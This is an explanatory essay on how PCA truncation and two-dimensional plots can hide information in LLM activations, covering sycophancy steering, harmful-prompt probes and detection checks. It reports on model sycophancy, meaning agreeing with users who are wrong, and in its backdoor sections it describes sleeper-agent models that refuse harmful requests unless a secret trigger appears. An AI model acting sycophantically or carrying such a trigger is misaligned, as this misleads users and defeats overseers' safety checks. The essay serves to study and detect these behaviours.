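Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that their method of controlling sycophancy failed when they left out the part of the activation outside their chosen principal components. The method's design suggests an explanation for this failure other than sycophancy depending on low-variance directions.

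They wrote 200 pairs of prompts based on multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair ended with the same answer letter, but in one of them that letter stood for the user's mistaken choice, and in the other for the answer the model gave when it had heard no opinion. They subtracted the two activations in each pair and applied PCA to the differences, keeping 100 components for Llama and Qwen and 150 for Gemma. To control a model, they split each activation into a part z inside this subspace and a remainder r, and rebuilt it as

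μ + β²z + βr

where μ is the average of the paired differences and β is the control setting. At β = 1, the activation doesn't change. Above 1, the model should become more honest, and below 1 more sycophantic.

Chen and colleagues measured how reliably this worked using the rank correlation between β and the model's behaviour. A correlation of 1 means that raising β always moves behaviour in the intended direction. The correlation averaged 0.92 across three models and three datasets, but it fell to −0.21 when they kept only the part inside the subspace and to 0.18 when they kept only the remainder.

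Keeping only the part inside the subspace is a drastic change because it deletes everything outside 100 directions of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations, even at β = 1. Chen and colleagues report that at the highest setting, some models nearly always gave answers that were neither honest nor sycophantic. The models evidently need some of what was deleted to answer at all, which is unsurprising, and we can infer little about sycophancy from it.

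The subspace may also miss the main difference between sycophantic and honest activations. Before applying PCA, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average difference μ from every paired difference, so PCA captures only how the pairs vary around that average. If sycophancy moved every activation by exactly the same vector, all the centred differences would be zero and PCA would find nothing. The average difference, which a difference-of-means probe would use as its direction, can therefore lie largely in the remainder.

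PCA on paired differences also ranks directions by how much those differences vary, which may not match how much ordinary activations vary. The directions outside the top components could therefore include some of the largest components of the model's activations. The study is good evidence that a few principal components of a contrast don't capture everything needed to control a behaviour, but it provides little evidence about low-variance directions.

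### Backdoors, deception and prominent features

Linear probes can detect some of the properties that matter most for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes probing as a standard tool for finding signs of refusal and of implanted backdoors. For backdoors, it cites Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears (MacDiarmid et al., 2024).

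A successful probe doesn't show whether its direction ranks high or low in variance. As with any rare class, the rank depends on how often the backdoor's trigger occurs in the sample. A backdoor may appear in a leading component when half the test prompts contain the trigger, but PCA fitted on everyday prompts might still discard it.

Relying on the leading components also risks finding the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that unsupervised methods meant to discover what a language model knows can instead find whichever feature is most prominent. In an invented example, half of a set of statements are true, which shifts their activations by 2 units. Independently, half contain a distracting phrase, which shifts them by 6 units in a perpendicular direction. The phrase then adds nine times as much variance as truth does. If the activations otherwise vary equally in all directions,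 PC1 lies along the phrase direction. But with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, a supervised probe for truth would still separate true from false statements with d = 4 and an AUROC of about 0.998.

Benchmark results for PCA support the same conclusion. Barez and colleagues report that in tests by Wu and colleagues (2025), PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts in activations and at steering a model's behaviour. Simple supervised probes were better at detection than sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features without labels. These results show that the largest components often don't match the concepts people care about, but not that those concepts lie in the smallest components, since a concept can also be spread over many components of different sizes.

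The weights of a probe for deception or backdoors can be a misleading guide to where it gets its information, because a well-trained linear probe divides each gap between the class means by the variance. Suppose the gap is 2 along a component with variance 10, and 0.02 along a component with variance 0.1. Both weights are then 0.2 (2/10 and 0.02/0.1), but the large component contributes 2²/10 = 0.4 to the squared separation and the small one only 0.02²/0.1 = 0.004. A probe can thus put half of its weight on a small component that provides about 1 per cent of the separation. Removing a component and retraining the probe gives a much better measure of what that component contributes. The hate-speech study did retrain its detectors after truncation, but neither it nor the rhetorical-question study tested the discarded components on their own.

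Truncation doesn't have to lose a property that an existing probe can detect. The probe can run on the full embedding first, and its score adds only one number to each shortened vector. This doesn't help with a property that nobody thought to label before discarding the full embeddings, such as a new kind of abuse or a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

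## Two-dimensional PCA plots and how to check what they leave out

The scatter plot of PC1 against PC2 is the most drastic truncation in common use. Researchers colour the points by class, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and often judge from the plot whether a model distinguishes the classes.

### What the two axes keep

Each text becomes a dot, with its PC1 score on the horizontal axis and its PC2 score on the vertical axis. The squared distance between two texts in the full space equals their squared distance in the plot plus their squared distance along all the other components. Texts are therefore at least as far apart as their dots, and texts whose dots touch may be far apart in the full space. A visible gap between two classes is evidence of a real difference between their embeddings, but classes that overlap in the plot may still differ along the other components.

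How much variance a two-dimensional plot omits differs widely between datasets. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, collected human ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were. They also ran the prompts through the language model Qwen3-4B and averaged each prompt's last-layer activations. The first 42 principal components of these averages held 64 per cent of the variance, and the first 119 held 95 per cent. The paper doesn't report the share held by PC1 and PC2 alone, but we can work out an upper limit. Components 43 to 119 hold an average of 0.4 per cent each. Because components are ordered by variance, each of components 3 to 42 must hold at least that much, or at least 16 per cent together. That leaves at most 48 per cent for the first two, so a plot of them would omit more than half of the variance.

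A larger sample might need even more components. *Natural Language Embeddings of Synthesis and Testing conditions Enhance Glass Dissolution Prediction* (2026) points out that PCA can't produce more components than there are texts, however long the embeddings are. Subtracting the mean lowers this limit by one, so 150 prompts can vary along at most 149 directions.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes hidden states as low-dimensional because fewer than 10 per cent of the dimensions often account for nearly all the variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that could still mean about 400 components. The leading components captured broad features of a passage, such as whether it was about physics, while texts that scored high on lower components contained vocabulary from particular subfields. The evidence for the lower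 components comes from reading examples by hand, so it is only suggestive.

The training method also affects what a two-dimensional plot shows. *MatBind* (2026), a study of embeddings for materials science, found no clear clusters on PC1 and PC2. The paper describes this as normal for contrastive training, which places matching items close together and others apart, because such training encourages a model to use all its dimensions. Many sentence encoders are trained in a similar way.

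Some plots capture nearly all the variance. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), PC1 explains 95.2 per cent of the variance and PC2 another 2.6 per cent, although the vectors measure how parts of a model respond to changes in the data and are not embeddings. A plot that captures most of the variance may still be uninformative, because a few very large activations can account for that variance, as in GPT-2. Plotting software may also stretch each axis to fill the frame, which makes a component with 2.6 per cent of the variance look as wide as one with 95 per cent.

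### Two classes that overlap in a plot but not in the full space

Suppose that two classes of text have means 5σ apart, where σ is a unit of length. A tenth of the squared difference, 2.5σ², lies in the plotted plane, where texts of the same class have a standard deviation of 5σ in every direction. The other 22.5σ² lies along a discarded direction, where the standard deviation is only σ. If the scores vary independently within each class and follow normal distributions, the results are:

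| | Distance between means | Standard deviation within a class | Separation (d) | AUROC | Best accuracy with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotted plane | 1.58σ | 5σ | 0.32 | 0.59 | 56% |
| Discarded direction | 4.74σ | σ | 4.74 | 0.9996 | 99% |
| Full space | 5σ | differs by direction | 4.75 | 0.9996 | 99% |

The separation in the plot is √2.5/5, or 0.32, and the AUROC is Φ(0.32/√2), or 0.59. Along the discarded direction, the separation is √22.5, or 4.74. Squared separations along independent directions add up, so the separation in the full space is d = √(0.32² + 4.74²) = 4.75. The two classes would overlap almost completely in the plot, although a linear probe on the full space could separate them nearly every time.

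PCA would leave out the useful direction even if the two classes were equally common in the sample. The class difference would raise the variance along it from σ² to about 6.6σ², still far below the 25σ² of the plotted directions. (It would also tilt the plotted plane slightly towards the class difference, which would raise the AUROC in the plot to about 0.61.)

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, found something similar in a real model, Google's chat model Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. They fitted PCA to harmful and harmless prompts together, using the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. The two kinds of prompt look mixed on a plot of PC1 and PC2, but a flat plane can separate them once PC3 is added. PC3 is still a high-variance component, so this case shows the limit of two-dimensional plots but is not evidence of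 a signal in the lowest-variance directions.

The component that separates the labels can also change with small choices in the set-up, such as which token the activations come from. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) applies PCA to the differences between the activations of paired, contrasting prompts, then classifies using one component at a time. On a dataset of comparisons, PC1 was 100 per cent accurate when the activations came from the answer token. When they came from the full stop, PC1 scored 56 per cent and PC2 52 per cent, both close to guessing, while PC4 scored 94 per cent. A plot of PC1 against PC2 would have missed the distinction at the full stop.

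### Reading too much into overlap

Researchers still sometimes use overlap in a two-dimensional plot to explain why detectors perform poorly. *HD-NDEs* (2025), a paper on detecting falsehoods, plots true and false statements on two components and finds that they overlap heavily in one dataset. It concludes that this is why other detectors do little better than guessing on that dataset. But a detector that uses the full activation isn't limited to the two plotted components, so the overlap can't by itself explain the poor results. The paper's own detector clearly outperformed the others on the same dataset, which suggests that the model's activations contained some information that separates true from false statements.

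### Clusters that reflect something else

The opposite error is to assume that two visible clusters reflect the property of interest. If the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, the two sets may also differ in topic, length or format, and any of these can separate them in a plot. In the bilingual embeddings of Wada and colleagues, PC1 and PC2 separated words by language. If the harmful texts in such a sample were mostly in one language, the clusters would appear to reflect harmfulness.

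Even the axes may have little to do with the texts in the plot. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) applied PCA to the embedded vocabulary of four books. All four shared the same PC1, which the paper attributes to the embedding space itself. One end of PC2 varied by book, with military words in *War and Peace* and river words in *Great Expectations*, but the other end had the same colloquial vocabulary in every novel. Someone who plotted only one of these books could easily mistake a general feature of the embeddings for a theme of the book.

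Several studies have presented harmful and harmless prompts as clearly separate groups in plots of activations. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what probes learn from such data. The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored above 95 per cent in most cases, so the harmful and harmless prompts differed a lot in wording.

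Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep their structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. With Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from the AdvBench collection, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 20.6 per cent, because the probe still flagged about 79 per cent of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also rephrased the rewrites to remove the typical instruction pattern, accuracy recovered to 96 per cent. Alarming words also affected the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

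These experiments show that the probes relied heavily on phrasing, which was correlated with harm in their training data, but not that the activations lack information about harm itself. Training a probe on harmful prompts and matched harmless rewrites would better test whether the activations contain that information.

One remedy is to remove differences in vocabulary before making the plot. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts with 161,430 prompts labelled harmful and a set of harmless ones. In each round, a classifier based on word frequencies is trained to separate the two sets, and only the half of the harmful prompts that it separates least well is kept for the next round. By the end, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two sets. Clusters that remain after this filtering are unlikely to come from vocabulary alone, although format could still produce them. The filter may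 discard typical harmful prompts, which often contain distinctive words.

### What a plot is good for

A plot is a quick way to find duplicates, outliers and unexpected groups. Colouring the dots by length, source, language and format, as well as by class, can reveal a nuisance variable before anyone trains a probe.

A clear gap between classes in a PCA plot can also make a probe's result more credible. When an embedding has more coordinates than there are texts, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it is unlikely to separate large classes cleanly by chance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports clear separation on the leading components of two models for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people to give false answers. Linear probes on the same layers had AUROCs of 0.914 and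 0.915.

The plot and the probe support each other there, but both could depend on the same nuisance variable. *HD-NDEs* also reports a clear separation on TruthfulQA and attributes it partly to its choice of statements that differed greatly in wording.

### A procedure for checking the discarded components

The following steps test whether the components missing from a plot, or from a truncated embedding, carry a particular distinction.

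1. Fit PCA on the training texts only, and apply the same mean and components to the test texts. Otherwise the test texts help to choose the components, and truncation appears to preserve them better than it would preserve new ones. The problem is worst in small samples. The 149 components of 150 prompts reproduce all 150 exactly, but a new prompt will usually have a part that lies outside them. To avoid this kind of leakage, Vaičiukynas and colleagues fitted PCA separately on each training split. If several texts come from the same source, they should all go on the same side of the split, because near-duplicates can inflate the test score.

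2. Vary the number of components and score each version on held-out texts. A plot corresponds to a single point on this curve, and the rest of the curve shows whether performance is still improving. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) did this for probes that identify the type of reasoning step a language model is performing. Across models, the average AUROC was 0.846 to 0.908 with 8 components and 0.872 to 0.938 with 128, with only small gains after 32. The probe should be one that can use low-variance directions, such as logistic regression on rescaled components, because a difference-of-means probe may miss them.

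Testing on held-out texts matters because adding components nearly always improves the fit to the training data. In the study of harm ratings, a regression on 42 components explained 33.9 per cent of the variance in ratings, and a regression that could choose from 119 components explained 39.1 per cent. Li and colleagues report no held-out test of these regressions. With 150 prompts, an ordinary regression on 42 unrelated predictors would explain about 28 per cent (42/149) of the variance by chance. The rise from 33.9 to 39.1 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the later components carry information about harm.

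3. Train a probe on the discarded components alone, then repeat the whole process with shuffled labels. The first probe can find information that step 2 would miss because the large components also carry it. The shuffled runs show what scores chance can produce. With 100 test texts in each class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a score of 0.55 would mean little. Shuffling does not rule out nuisance variables, because it breaks the link between the label and length or wording too. A baseline that uses only length and word counts helps to check for those.

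4. Run the detector on all the components, rotated but not truncated. With the same centring in both versions, this separates the effect of truncation from those of rotation and mean subtraction. The hate-speech study lacked such a run.

5. Compare the components with random subspaces of the same size. A random choice of 64 dimensions out of 1,024 keeps on average a sixteenth of the squared distance between two class means. If the classes are 5 standard deviations apart and the variation within them is equal in every direction, this leaves d = 1.25 and an AUROC of 0.81. A score of 0.81 from the 64 smallest components would thus show that they carry information, but no more than an arbitrary set of directions. If the test removes directions from a working model, the random changes should also match the original ones in length, as in Xu's experiment.

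6. Report rare classes separately. If one text in 100 belongs to a rare class and truncation makes a detector miss all of them, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. AUROC can also look good when most alarms are false. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, a study of detecting wrong answers from language models, also report the area under the precision–recall curve for a dataset in which fewer than 10 per cent of answers were wrong. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive texts that the detector flags. On this measure, a random detector scores about the share of positives in the data, instead of 0.5. Small classes also give uncertain results. With 10 positive and 1,000 negative test texts, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

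7. Repeat the test with realistic class shares, both when fitting PCA and when scoring the detector, because a component's rank depends on how common each class is.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows how much the last step can matter. It studies a backdoored model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The sample had 313 harmful prompts, 313 similar harmless ones, and copies of the harmful prompts with the trigger added. PC1 and PC2 separated the triggered prompts from the rest when PCA was fitted with all 313 of them, but not when it was fitted with only 10. If the trigger shifts activations by the same distance in both cases, it adds about 14 times as much variance to the sample with 313 triggered prompts as to the one with 10.

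Zhong and Raghunathan also cite tests by Wu and colleagues of a PCA-based method for detecting concepts in activations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.695 when half the examples were positive to 0.038 when 1 per cent were. Any detector that raises false alarms gets a lower F1 score when positive examples are rarer, so not all of this drop is due to PCA. But flagging every text would have scored 0.667 and 0.020, so the method's 0.695 was only slightly better and was high mainly because half the examples were positive.
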